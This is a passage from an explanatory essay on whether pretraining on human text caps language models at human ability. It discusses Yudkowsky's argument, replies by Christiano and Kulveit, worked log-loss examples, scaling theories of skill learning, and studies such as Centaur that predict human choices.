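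Cao and Vempala also point out that describing a set of texts by the probability of each whole document gives the same information as describing it by the probability of each next token. Their theorem shows that this equivalence doesn't account for the amount of computation needed, since a short program can generate documents whose next tokens no efficient program can predict.

The assumption that factoring is hard looks less safe than it once did. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models, but they did not name the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects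 anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, an encryption method that relies on factoring being hard. Rumours of a fast factoring method had spread in late November, though on little evidence, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Mathematicians already had one fast method, Shor's algorithm, but it needs a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built.

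If factoring turns out to be easy, the theorem about primes fails, but one could build a similar text from any other one-way function. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the newer post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. A fast factoring method would also illustrate the no-ceiling claim well, because a model that discovered one during pretraining would have lowered its loss on every line of this kind, even if none of the writers knew the method.

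### Why the order matters

The same multiplication written as "101 × 103 = 10403" is no harder to predict than to write. The two primes come first, so the model has to multiply them, just as the writer did. Both lines contain the same numbers, so the first is harder to predict only because of their order.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game and no games played by computers. Titotal argued that it would focus on modelling how a top player like Magnus Carlsen thinks, and that the chess engine Stockfish would crush it. Tom Shlomi agreed that a predictor can't do better than the original process if it always predicts each event from the events that led to it, but pointed out that texts often give the outcome first.

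The ceiling claim is strongest in the case Shlomi conceded, where a text records each step of a process in order and leaves out nothing that influenced the next step. A predictor could then run the producer's own process from the current point. If the process involves chance, the predictor could run it many times and count the results. This gives the true probabilities and so reaches the entropy floor, so there is no reason for pretraining on such a text to reward any ability the producer lacks.

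Now suppose that each chess record names the winner before it lists the moves. In a certain position, people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. White goes on to win 40% of the games after A and 80% of the games after B. Among the games headed "White wins", the share with move A is

0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.82,

and the share with move B is 0.18. To predict these games well, a model has to know how much better B is, even if none of the players knew. Pretraining therefore rewards it for judging positions better than they did.

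Shlomi went further and said that a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level if given the header "This is a game which white wins". The example shows why that need not happen. With the header, the model still plays A about four times out of five, and at a temperature near 0 it always plays A. To find the better move, one would have to compare the model's probabilities with and without the header. The header multiplies the probability of B by 1.82 and that of A by 0.91, and the ratio between these factors, two to one, matches the ratio between the moves' winning rates. Titotal allowed that a future model might beat the best human by recognising what winning games look like, but thought that an engine would still be far stronger for the same amount of computation.

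Shlomi's most extreme example is a text that lists the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs. The writer can compute each output from its input in one pass through the circuit, but a predictor sees the output first and has to search for an input that produces it. A perfect predictor of such texts could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Shlomi thought that GPT-9 would almost certainly not manage this, and attributed this to the limits of training methods and network designs rather than to the loss function.

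Ordinary texts also put results before causes, though the causes are usually easier to work out. A teacher who wants an integration exercise can start from x² sin x and differentiate it by routine rules to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. The textbook prints the result as the problem and x² sin x as the answer. Integration has no equally simple set of rules, so predicting the answer takes more skill than making up the exercise. Still, a good student can solve it, which is far easier than factoring a 270-digit number.

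### Writers who only record

Predicting a text is sometimes harder than writing it because the writer has seen something the model has not. In the hospital example, *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the person writing the report has the laboratory result, while the model has to guess it from the patient's symptoms.

The doctor's medical knowledge doesn't limit how well a model can predict the result the doctor writes down. Suppose the doctor had guessed before the result arrived, giving "elevated" 80%, "normal" 15% and anything else 5%. If the true frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, as before, guesses like this would have an average loss of 1.45 bits. The model in the example averages 1.34 bits, so it already forecasts better than this doctor, and it can still improve until it reaches the entropy floor of 1.295 bits. This argument doesn't depend on the existence of one-way functions or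 on any other unproved assumption.

In the prime example, better reasoning can bring the loss down to zero because the product 10403 determines its factors. The symptoms don't determine the ammonia level, so a model that hasn't seen the blood test can't reach zero loss on the result, however intelligent it is. One commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* wrote that getting zero loss on records of stock prices would in principle take an enormously capable model. In practice, the entropy floor for tomorrow's price is probably well above zero, in which case no model could reach zero loss.

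In the astronomical example, a model's loss falls gradually as it better understands how the planets move. To predict where Tycho Brahe will record Mars tonight, a model could begin by assuming that the planet will move as far as it did last night. This works badly when Mars appears to reverse direction, so a model that can predict the reversals gets a lower loss. Each time the model halves its typical error, its loss falls by about one bit per position, until its errors are as small as Brahe's measurement errors. Brahe did not know that the planets move in ellipses, which Johannes Kepler later showed using Brahe's figures.

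But the loss depends only on the predicted positions, and a model could get those right without discovering that the orbit is an ellipse. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions in a note that models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

The commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* who brought up stock prices also gave the results sections of scientific papers as an example. If people could predict the results, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiment. This is a good example, but it applies better to abstracts. Most papers summarise their findings there, so a model that reaches the results section has often read the main result already. In the abstract, the model has to predict the findings from only the title and the opening sentences, which is hard.

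The post gives the example of a person typing up games between two copies of Stockfish. The typist may be a poor chess player, but the model can minimise its loss only by predicting moves as well as Stockfish chooses them. In the post, a model has "learned chess" if either the network contains something that works as a chess engine, or someone could build a short, quick engine around the model by repeatedly prompting it to continue a Stockfish game and playing the predicted move.

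These games show that the typist's ability doesn't limit the model's. However, the moves appear in the order Stockfish chose them, so running Stockfish is enough to predict them, and training doesn't reward ability beyond Stockfish's. Someone could therefore defend a revised ceiling claim, in which a model can't become more intelligent than the producer of its text, meaning the writer together with whatever the writer recorded. This makes sense for the chess games, but the producer of Brahe's journal is Brahe together with the solar system, and there is no sensible answer to how intelligent that combination is. The revised claim either doesn't apply to such texts or has to fall back on Brahe's ability, which is not the limit.

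### Hours of writing and a fixed amount of computation

People can spend hours or days writing a text that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. In a transformer, each prediction passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can depend on. Yudkowsky used 200 steps as a rough figure for GPT-4. A longer text lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit. The model can also do some of the work early. If Anyone Builds It cites Anthropic research that found Claude planning more than one word ahead, but such planning doesn't raise the limit either.

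Yudkowsky gives the example of a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write. A model gets the lowest loss if it can work out each rhyme on the fly, so pretraining rewards doing the writer's work much faster than the writer did. The task therefore requires more than the writer's ability, but only in speed, which is no reason to expect better rhymes. An actual model is also less likely to succeed because it has a fixed number of sequential steps to compute each token.

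Models that reason in writing before they answer can get around this limit, because they read back what they have written, so each token adds steps to the chain. If a model has 200 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its final answer can depend on up to 200,000 steps in a row. Such a model could factor 10403 by writing out the 26 divisions. It could also produce a line with large primes, because, like the human writer, it could choose the primes first, note them down, multiply them and then write the line.

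A model that writes a polynomial number of tokens still couldn't predict the factors of a large product that someone else had chosen, because it is a polynomial-time algorithm, and Cao and Vempala assume that no such algorithm can factor these products. Newsroom America reports that Claude helped factor the 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, not by discovering a new algorithm. A system that can run other programs for days can find factors that no language model could produce in a single pass.

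During ordinary pretraining, the model can't write out its reasoning before predicting the next word, and the text rarely includes the notes and drafts that the writer threw away. Written reasoning therefore makes a finished model much more capable, but it doesn't remove the time limit on the predictions scored in pretraining.

### Predicting other people's mistakes

People often argue that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than its writers, because the text is full of errors that the model will learn to make. Yudkowsky answered that an actress who knows someone well enough can foresee that person's mistakes and make them on purpose, without being as prone to error herself.

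Suppose a pupil who always forgets to carry writes "47 + 38 = 75". A model that has seen the pupil's earlier sums should expect 75, though the correct answer is 85. Writing 75 doesn't show whether the model can add correctly, because a program that adds each column separately and never carries would predict this pupil perfectly without being able to do the sum. Kulveit similarly objected that emulating the process behind a systematic error is often the simplest way to predict it.

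The example works better when the text comes from many people. To predict a pile of unsigned worksheets, a model has to work out from the first few answers on each one what kind of mistakes the pupil makes, if any, and add correctly for the pupils who make none. If the teacher has marked each answer with a tick or a cross, predicting the mark also requires the right answer, even when the pupil's answer is wrong. A model that predicts all of this well can do more than any pupil who makes mistakes, although it will still write 75 when it continues the worksheet of the pupil who never carries.

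Yudkowsky thought that working out who is speaking could be harder than anything the speaker does. Someone asked to make up random words might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker needs no particular skill to say "mongo", but a predictor that had read their entire social media history would need an extraordinary understanding of them to give the word a probability of 20%. Yudkowsky said existing models were far from able to do this. The entropy floor may also rule out such a prediction, because no one knows whether the speaker's history contains enough information for it.

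### What the examples prove

Some texts are easier to predict with abilities that their writers lacked. The ammonia reports and Brahe's journal show this without any unproved assumption, while the primes and hashes show it only if the functions behind them are hard to reverse, which is unproved. Such texts are enough to establish the no-ceiling claim.

Predicting a text is not always harder than writing it, as "101 × 103 = 10403" shows. The examples also don't show how much training rewards the ability to predict the harder texts. A model that can't factor the number on Weis's page loses roughly 440 bits on the first prime. Spread over 20 trillion tokens of training text, this adds about 0.00000000002 bits to the average loss per token. The reward for learning to factor is therefore almost zero for a single line like this, and becomes substantial only if many texts require the same ability.

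The example with prime numbers has another weakness as evidence about real models. If factoring is as hard as Cao and Vempala assume, no efficient model will ever predict such lines, however long it trains. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT obviously wouldn't succeed with primes of any significant size. A model is more likely to surpass its writers on texts like the hospital reports or the integration exercises, where predicting the text is harder than writing it but still feasible for a program of realistic size. Christiano's and Kulveit's objections concern what a model with limited computing power will actually learn from such texts.

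## Why a hard task does not make a capable predictor

Near the end of his 2023 post, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human. But a model can do a very hard task badly, so the difficulty of the task doesn't show that a model trained on it is at least as capable as a human. Christiano and Kulveit raised similar objections in the comments, each with a different argument.

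### Hard to do perfectly, easy to do badly

Christiano agreed with much of the post, and expected GPTs to think in ways very unlike people and to become much smarter than people in the limit. But he didn't think it meant much to call the training task harder than being human. A model can go on lowering its loss almost indefinitely, and GPT-4 was nowhere near the lowest possible loss. One can't infer much about GPT-4 from the difficulty of its task without also knowing how well it performs.

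The order may reverse once the comparison includes the level of performance. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task. He also thought that nearly perfect genetic fitness was probably harder to achieve than nearly perfect log loss, so if the standard is perfection, the task people face from evolution may be the harder one. That difficulty does not show that people are nearly perfect at leaving descendants.

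Another reader asked why the difficulty of a task should matter less when a model is far from the limit. Christiano replied with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. (The encryption has to include random digits, or the player could encrypt all three moves with the public key and see which one matches.) A perfect player would win every game by breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the games, so the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by a trained program that wins 33% of the time.

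The same game can be scored with log loss. The encrypted message determines the move, so the lowest possible loss is zero, but a predictor that gives each move a probability of one third has a loss of 1.585 bits. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. A predictor that counts past moves reduces its loss to 1.5 bits, and a player who uses the counts can choose paper every time and win half the games. If the moves follow no other pattern, any further improvement requires breaking the cipher.

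The game shows only that the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence about an imperfect player. It doesn't show that the losses of real models are easy to reach, because ordinary text allows easier improvements at every stage, and a model with a lower loss has usually learned something. How much ability a given loss requires is a separate question, and it can be surprisingly little. GPT-2 small, for example, predicted text better than people did, although it wrote less coherently.

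### Comparing a task with a person

Kulveit began from the fact that people are predictors too. Part of what a brain does is reduce the error in its predictions of sensory input. If there is no limit on how accurate those predictions must be, this task is about as hard and as general as predicting the internet, because both lead to understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. A friend of Kulveit's analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper that reported the Higgs particle, work that requires a human brain to model what enormous numbers of particle collisions will produce.

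Yudkowsky answered that he meant being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He said he had not compared that task with every possible description of what a brain does. Kulveit called comparing "being a human" with GPT's task a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as adding a number to a word. "Being a human" describes a system that performs at a certain level, while "predicting the internet" describes a task with no required level of performance. The two can be compared only when both have a threshold. The table lists the three comparisons Kulveit considered.

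| Predicting what the eye receives | Predicting internet text | Which is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Perfectly | Neither |
| Well enough to function as a typical person | Almost perfectly | The text |
| Well enough to function as a typical person | As well as GPT-4 | Unclear, since people manage only the first and GPT-4 only the second |

Yudkowsky's sentence is true for the comparison in the second line of the table, but Kulveit found that comparison uninformative because no existing model predicts text almost perfectly. The third line describes real systems, and neither ranks above the other. Kulveit added that a phone can easily remember a 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but this doesn't make the phone more intelligent.

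Kulveit also explained that people do badly at GPT-4's task because it involves modelling the writing of all humanity, which is too broad for one mind. Similarly, a person would be worse than Amazon's software at recommending products to a hundred million customers, but probably better at it for one customer they had studied. Kulveit thought humanity as a whole would do significantly better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person in depth and predicted that person's writing.

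His main point was that people and language models both have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce error most. The behavior a loss function would reward is therefore a poor guide to what a system will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and a perfect method would pay extremely well, but the prize has not made anyone able to do it. A reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post makes the same point. It offers the reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P is different from NP, but the hard task and large reward do not make the reader any smarter.

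A language model differs from this reader in one way, because training changes its parameters after every batch of text. But each change is only a small step from the model's current parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. If no small step towards breaking a cipher lowers the loss, this kind of training can't begin to teach the model to break it.

### What Yudkowsky meant to refute

When Kulveit pressed the point, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering the ceiling claim, that imitating human text never requires abilities humans lack. He had not meant that predicting text perfectly is harder than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved for, and he agreed that this was false. Kulveit agreed that the argument from imitation was wrong, but still thought parts of the post were a bad justification for that conclusion. He preferred to treat text as the model's sensory input, which the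 entire universe produces, just as it produces what human eyes and ears take in. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes nearly the same argument.

The dispute resumed when readers of the forum LessWrong reviewed the posts of 2023. Yudkowsky's post came 35th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. One reviewer complained that voters had rewarded a famous author and a correct conclusion even though the argument was "locally invalid", meaning that a step in it didn't follow. A defender replied that the critics were wrong to focus on the minimum of the loss function, which no model will reach, because the post was about the function's slope at the point where a model is as capable as a human. The examples show that becoming more capable would still lower the loss at that point.

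The critic accepted this broader argument and objected only to the sentence about the task being harder than being human. Another reader also defended the sentence, taking it to mean that the task leaves room for improvement above human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. The reader added that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. A third reader, who objected that the post defended a weaker claim than the one it stated, noted that being human also leaves room for improvement above human intelligence, since smarter people are better at it.

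On the intended reading, the sentence is correct and supports the no-ceiling claim. But that claim implies little about any particular system, as the example of pi shows. There is no limit to how far a system could exceed humans at calculating pi, and a simple program far exceeds every human without being intelligent in any broad sense. The defence based on the slope is better because it concerns a model that could exist. But it establishes only the slope's direction, and what a real model learns also depends on how steep the slope is.

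### How little the loss rewards a rare skill

Suppose that a skill saves 10 bits on each token where it matters, which is roughly what a model gains by going from a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty. If the skill matters for one token in a million, learning it lowers the average loss by

10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 bits.

Predicting commas slightly better might save only 0.02 bits on each token it affects, but if it affects one token in twenty, it lowers the average by 0.001 bits per token, a hundred times as much.

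The loss weights all tokens equally, regardless of which ones people care about. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing the model will look at which country it predicts next, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much towards the score.

A small effect on the average can still be large in total. In a training text of 20 trillion tokens, the skill would matter 20 million times and save 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes of compressed text. If a short program could provide the skill, a compressor with room for the program would save far more bits than the program takes up. But a neural network has a limited number of parameters, and it needs them for other skills too. Training also has to find the skill from very few examples at a time. If it adjusts the parameters after every million tokens, the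 skill helps predict only about one token in each batch.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this competition into a theory. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model has either learned or not. A well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and the k-th skill on the list helps with a share of tokens proportional to

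k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. If every skill saves the same amount when it applies, the loss that remains after n skills is proportional to the total frequency of all the skills not yet learned. That total is roughly proportional to n^−α. The average loss therefore falls smoothly and ever more slowly, although the model learns each skill all at once.

In the Pythia family of language models, the researchers found that loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. If the number of skills grows in proportion to size, as assumed in the theory, a model has to learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the part of the loss that skills can remove. Under the same theory, a model that must see 1,000 examples to learn a skill that matters for one token in a million needs about a billion tokens.

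Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network read 100 binary digits and had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, predictions of some tokens also improved suddenly at a certain model size. Predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, though, which suggests that many skills contribute to a typical prediction.

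The theory also treats skills as independent, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) identifies as a weakness. Research surveyed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply what a narrow skill requires. A student who knows algebra and the rules of differentiation has much less left to learn about integration. If a rare skill is mostly made up of common ones, most of its parts help lower the loss far more often than the full skill does. The calculation with one token in a million is therefore most reliable for skills like factoring large numbers, for which nobody has published an efficient method built from common parts.

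### What size and the choice of data change

A model can fail to learn something even after training on it thousands of times. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using invented biographies that each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters had still learned almost none after about 3,000 passes through the biographies.

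The researchers compare a model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for the space it uses. In the small models, capacity used for web text lowered the loss more than the same capacity used for biographies, so the biographies were not worth learning. The researchers found a similar threshold when the rare material was a simple calculation, the slope of a line between two points.

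A larger model has capacity left over after learning the more valuable web text, so rarer facts become worth learning. Gu and colleagues measured how the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact changes with its size, and estimated that a model with ten times the capacity can learn facts about 14 times rarer. A larger model may therefore learn something that a small model ignores completely, so the small model's failure is not evidence that larger models will fail too.

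Developers can also change how often facts appear in the training text. In one test, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from a full set of 1.28 million biographies. Removing a random half of the set while keeping the biographies' share of the training text the same made each remaining biography appear twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37%. With real biographies from Wikipedia, adding very short versions of the same facts increased the number learned by up to 20 times. Adding more worked mathematics to the training text similarly makes mathematical skill more useful for reducing the loss, even though the loss function is the same.

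*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory of Michaud and colleagues to models that read the same text many times. Rereading the text adds no new rare skills to it, so a larger model benefits only if there is enough distinct text to learn such skills from.

"The task" is therefore a misleading name for what a model trains on. Two companies can both train models to predict human text but reward quite different abilities, because one includes more mathematics in its data or uses a larger network. The no-ceiling claim is true in both cases, but whether a particular superhuman ability is worth learning depends on such details.

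### What a predictor can do instead

When a token is too hard to predict, a model can lower its loss by spreading its probability over the possible answers. A program could write the hash lines from the previous section by choosing the phrase first, but a commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post points out that training would remove this strategy from a language model. Hashes often consist of characters with 16 equally likely values, so a model that gives each value the same probability has an average loss of 4 bits per character. A model that instead picks a phrase of its own and puts 99% on the first character of that phrase's hash will be wrong 15 times in 16, and its average loss on that character will be about 9.9 bits. The better predictor therefore writes worse lines, each consisting of a meaningless string followed by an unrelated text.

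Models also learn which words tend to go together, which is enough to produce fluent text with very little reasoning. One of the GPT-2 samples OpenAI published in 2019 is a science press release about unicorns, in which a scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn" and the next sentence calls them four-horned. In a battle scene from another sample, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Someone skimming these passages can easily miss the contradictions because the vocabulary, grammar and style are right. The number of horns affects only a word or two, so a model can predict nearly everything else in such a press release without keeping track of how many horns the animals have.

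People can also write this way. The economist Robin Hanson, who graded many student essays in eighteen years as a professor, thought that the median student mostly learns which words belong together. Most students get an exam question wrong when the right answer differs from the one these associations suggest. So fluent writing is weak evidence of reasoning in people too, and a better test is a question on which association and reasoning lead to different answers. GPT-2's mistakes show how little reasoning fluent text needs, but it is far behind current models, so its mistakes don't show how well they reason.

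A predictor may continue a question without answering it. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper describes asking a small text predictor on a laptop who was president in 1880. It continued with invented details in the style of a political history textbook. Piper notes that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini don't behave like this because their training went beyond prediction.

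The choice is similar for human errors. A model can copy systematic errors, such as those of the pupil who never carries. Kulveit treats random errors separately, and a model can mostly leave these unpredicted, apart from learning how often they occur.

The made-up word "mongo" from the previous section, which Yudkowsky's imagined mind gives a 20% probability, is one of the random errors. Yudkowsky compared predicting it to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip. Nobody predicts the chipping by behaving mostly like a handaxe, and this is a good reason to distinguish predicting someone from resembling them.

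Kulveit thought the "mongo" example a bad guide to real models. He wrote that a mind able to make this prediction would be far beyond superintelligence, and that a smart but limited mind would probably not put much effort into text introduced as random. A rough calculation supports this view. If 10,000 invented words are equally plausible, a model that can't tell them apart loses 13.3 bits on the word. The mind in the example would lose 2.3 bits, or 11 fewer. If people make up words like this once in ten million tokens, that difference lowers the average loss by about 0.000001 bits per token. The model could gain one of those 11 bits much more easily by learning enough about how invented words sound to rule out half of the candidates.

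These simpler strategies don't account for everything a model does. Kulveit thought GPT-4 had probably learned some of its methods because they helped it predict people, and had picked up others that were already implicit in human text. Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people say, or by predicting what they would say. Only experiments on trained models can answer that.

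### The objective and the mechanism

Some people make a similar jump from the training objective to the finished system when they say that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" and so cannot really think. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

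Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. According to a neuroscience theory called predictive coding, the brain those genes build learns partly by predicting what it will sense. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who adds two numbers just carries the one. Alexander thinks the same is true of language models. AI companies correspond to evolution and predicting tokens to predicting sensations, and neither determines what the resulting thoughts look like.

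He illustrates this with research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters it has used and compare that with the width of the line. The researchers found that it represents these quantities as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have worked this out just from knowing that the model was trained to predict tokens. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) also argue, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, that calling models "just next-token predictors" is not enough to deny them cognition.

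The argument against basing the ceiling claim on the objective alone applies equally to the claim that a model must be intelligent because perfect prediction would require intelligence. Evolution selected both bacteria and people for reproduction, but only people can do algebra. An objective that would reward intelligence can produce a system with very little of it, if simpler methods do well enough or the system has no room for better ones. The mechanism for line breaks is intricate, but it isn't evidence of much intelligence, because its task is counting characters.

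Alexander acknowledges that predicting tokens closely resembles predicting sensations but is not identical to it, and that the differences may matter. One difference is whether the predictor can act and see the results. Kulveit (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, finds that language models fit a theory of the brain called active inference in most respects, but that they lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. A child who expects a cup to stay on the edge of a table can let go of it and see whether it falls. A model in pretraining predicts the next word of a text that someone has already written, so its prediction cannot change that word.

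## Predicting what people write, what they do and what will happen

A model in pretraining only predicts words, but people who argue about how clever this makes it often move on to whether it can predict what the writers will do or what will happen to them. These are different tasks, and a predictor can be excellent at one and poor at the others. Predicting text means giving probabilities for the next words based on the earlier ones. Predicting an act means predicting what a given person will do in a given situation. Predicting an event means predicting what will happen based on the state of the world, or as much of it as anyone knows.

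### A diary, a purchase and a price

Suppose a woman goes into town 100 times and buys a book on 40 trips and a coffee on the other 60. In her diary she mentions 30 of the books but only 3 of the coffees, because books interest her more. After the words "In town I bought a", her diary continues with "book" 30 times out of 33, or 91% of the time.

A model that gives "book" 91% and "coffee" 9% has reached the entropy floor for this word. But if someone uses the same probabilities to predict what she will buy on a trip, the average log loss is

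0.4 × 0.138 + 0.6 × 3.459 = 2.13 bits.

A predictor that gave each purchase a 50% chance would lose only 1 bit, and one that used the true frequencies would lose 0.97. So a perfect predictor of the diary can predict her purchases worse than someone who has never heard of her. Her bank's software, which counts card payments, could get close to 0.97 bits without being able to write a sentence of the diary.

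The price she pays depends on the shop, so anyone with the price list can predict what a book will cost her without knowing anything about her. The diary model might have learned that she writes "a tenner" for any price around ten pounds. It would then predict her words perfectly but could still be wrong about the price by a pound.

The model could predict this woman's purchases better if it had also read a text that recorded them, such as a monthly budget listing all 60 coffees. Without such a text, it has read nothing that distinguishes her from a woman who bought only three.

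### What text leaves out

Most of what people do goes unrecorded, and their reasons often do too. Suppose two people both write "Stayed in tonight", one because she has no money and the other because she is tired. If nothing else they write depends on the reason, distinguishing the two reasons won't lower a model's log loss, so pretraining doesn't reward it. But someone predicting whether each of them will go out after payday would need to know the reason.

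Writers also throw away drafts and delete sentences. The 2023 blog post *Process vs. Product* argues that this affects what a model can learn, because the model is trained on finished Sherlock Holmes stories and working programs without seeing how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots or how the programs were debugged. The next step in writing a textbook is often something other than adding the next word, such as revising the outline, looking up a fact or changing an example in an earlier chapter.

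Developers can record some of these steps. Google trained a programming tool on the sequence of edits its programmers made. When researchers started it on an empty file, it built a program much as a developer would, beginning with a working skeleton and then adding functions. But a log of edits doesn't record what a programmer was thinking between them. Post-training has since filled part of this gap by having models reason in writing and rewarding them for correct answers. The reasoning they learn this way need not resemble the writers' own thinking, though.

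### Sutton's claim and the replies

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, because the models learn from records of situations and what people did in them. He denied that a program can acquire a model of the world by mimicking people, who have one.

He also thought a prediction took more than a probability. By his definition, a system predicts something only if it then sees what happens and changes when the result surprises it. Patel objected that one can ask a chatbot what the user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but he didn't count the answer as a prediction, because the chatbot would not change if the user said something else. Patel replied that next-token prediction works this way, since the model predicts a token and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token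 is what the model should say, not how the world responds.

Patel is right about pretraining, where the next token comes from a text that someone else wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters whenever the model gave that token too little probability. Sutton's description fits a finished chatbot better, because its parameters normally stay the same whatever the user replies. Patel pointed out that models can still adapt within a conversation, for example by abandoning an approach to a maths problem that isn't working. But a system can predict the future accurately without learning from surprises, as a printed tide table does when it gives the time of high water to the minute.

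Sutskever had argued the opposite to Patel in March 2023, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. He accepted that the model learns statistics, but argued that to compress them it has to understand what in the world produces them. For human behaviour, that means people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, which he thought a model could deduce from predicting tokens. When Patel asked where a model would get the insight to imagine someone wiser than any real person, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

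Log loss supports Sutskever's claim to the extent that underlying causes affect the words. If the diarist is paid on the 25th, working this out helps predict many of her entries, so pretraining rewards it. Pretraining doesn't reward working out how many coffees she left unmentioned if no text depends on the number. Some texts, such as the hospital reports and Brahe's journal, record events directly, so predicting their words is almost the same as predicting the events. Sutton's claim is therefore too broad as a statement about what prediction can teach, but this argument doesn't show how much actual models have learned about people or the world.

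### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested on a large scale how well a language model could predict what people do. They made their model, Centaur, by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10.7 million choices. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options that pay out different amounts and has to find out which is better. The extra training used the same kind of loss as pretraining but counted only the tokens that recorded participants' choices.

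Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants, who had been left out of its training. For each choice, a model was given a description of the experiment and what that participant had done so far. Centaur's average loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they are equivalent to giving every choice the participants made a probability of 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

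Without extra training, Llama predicted people's choices almost as well as theories designed for the purpose. This result is the most relevant to the argument about text, because general training on text had taught Llama a good deal about how people behave in such tasks. Training it on actual choices then improved its predictions considerably.

Centaur also did well on experiments unlike those it had trained on. One training task used a story about spaceships searching planets for treasure. On a version with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for the specialised model. For another task, it had trained on versions with two options and with more than three. On a version with three, its loss was 0.42, against 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the specialised model. The researchers had left logical reasoning out of the training data, and Centaur still had a lower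 loss than Llama on it, 1.65 against 1.92.

Binz and colleagues then had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices, with its own earlier choices as input. In the spaceship task, some people plan ahead using what they know about the planets, others repeat choices that were rewarded, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar spread, so it had learned more than how the average participant behaves. In another study, participants guessed what a person or an artificial agent would choose in economic games. Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time, but the artificial agent's only 35% of the time. The human participants had also been better at predicting people.

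Critics dispute what this shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) addresses the related inference that a model that matches people's behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it. These criticisms are a serious problem for Centaur as a theory of cognition, which is how Binz and colleagues hoped psychologists would use it, but they are no objection to its predictions. If the critics are right, a program can predict people's choices without choosing as people do.

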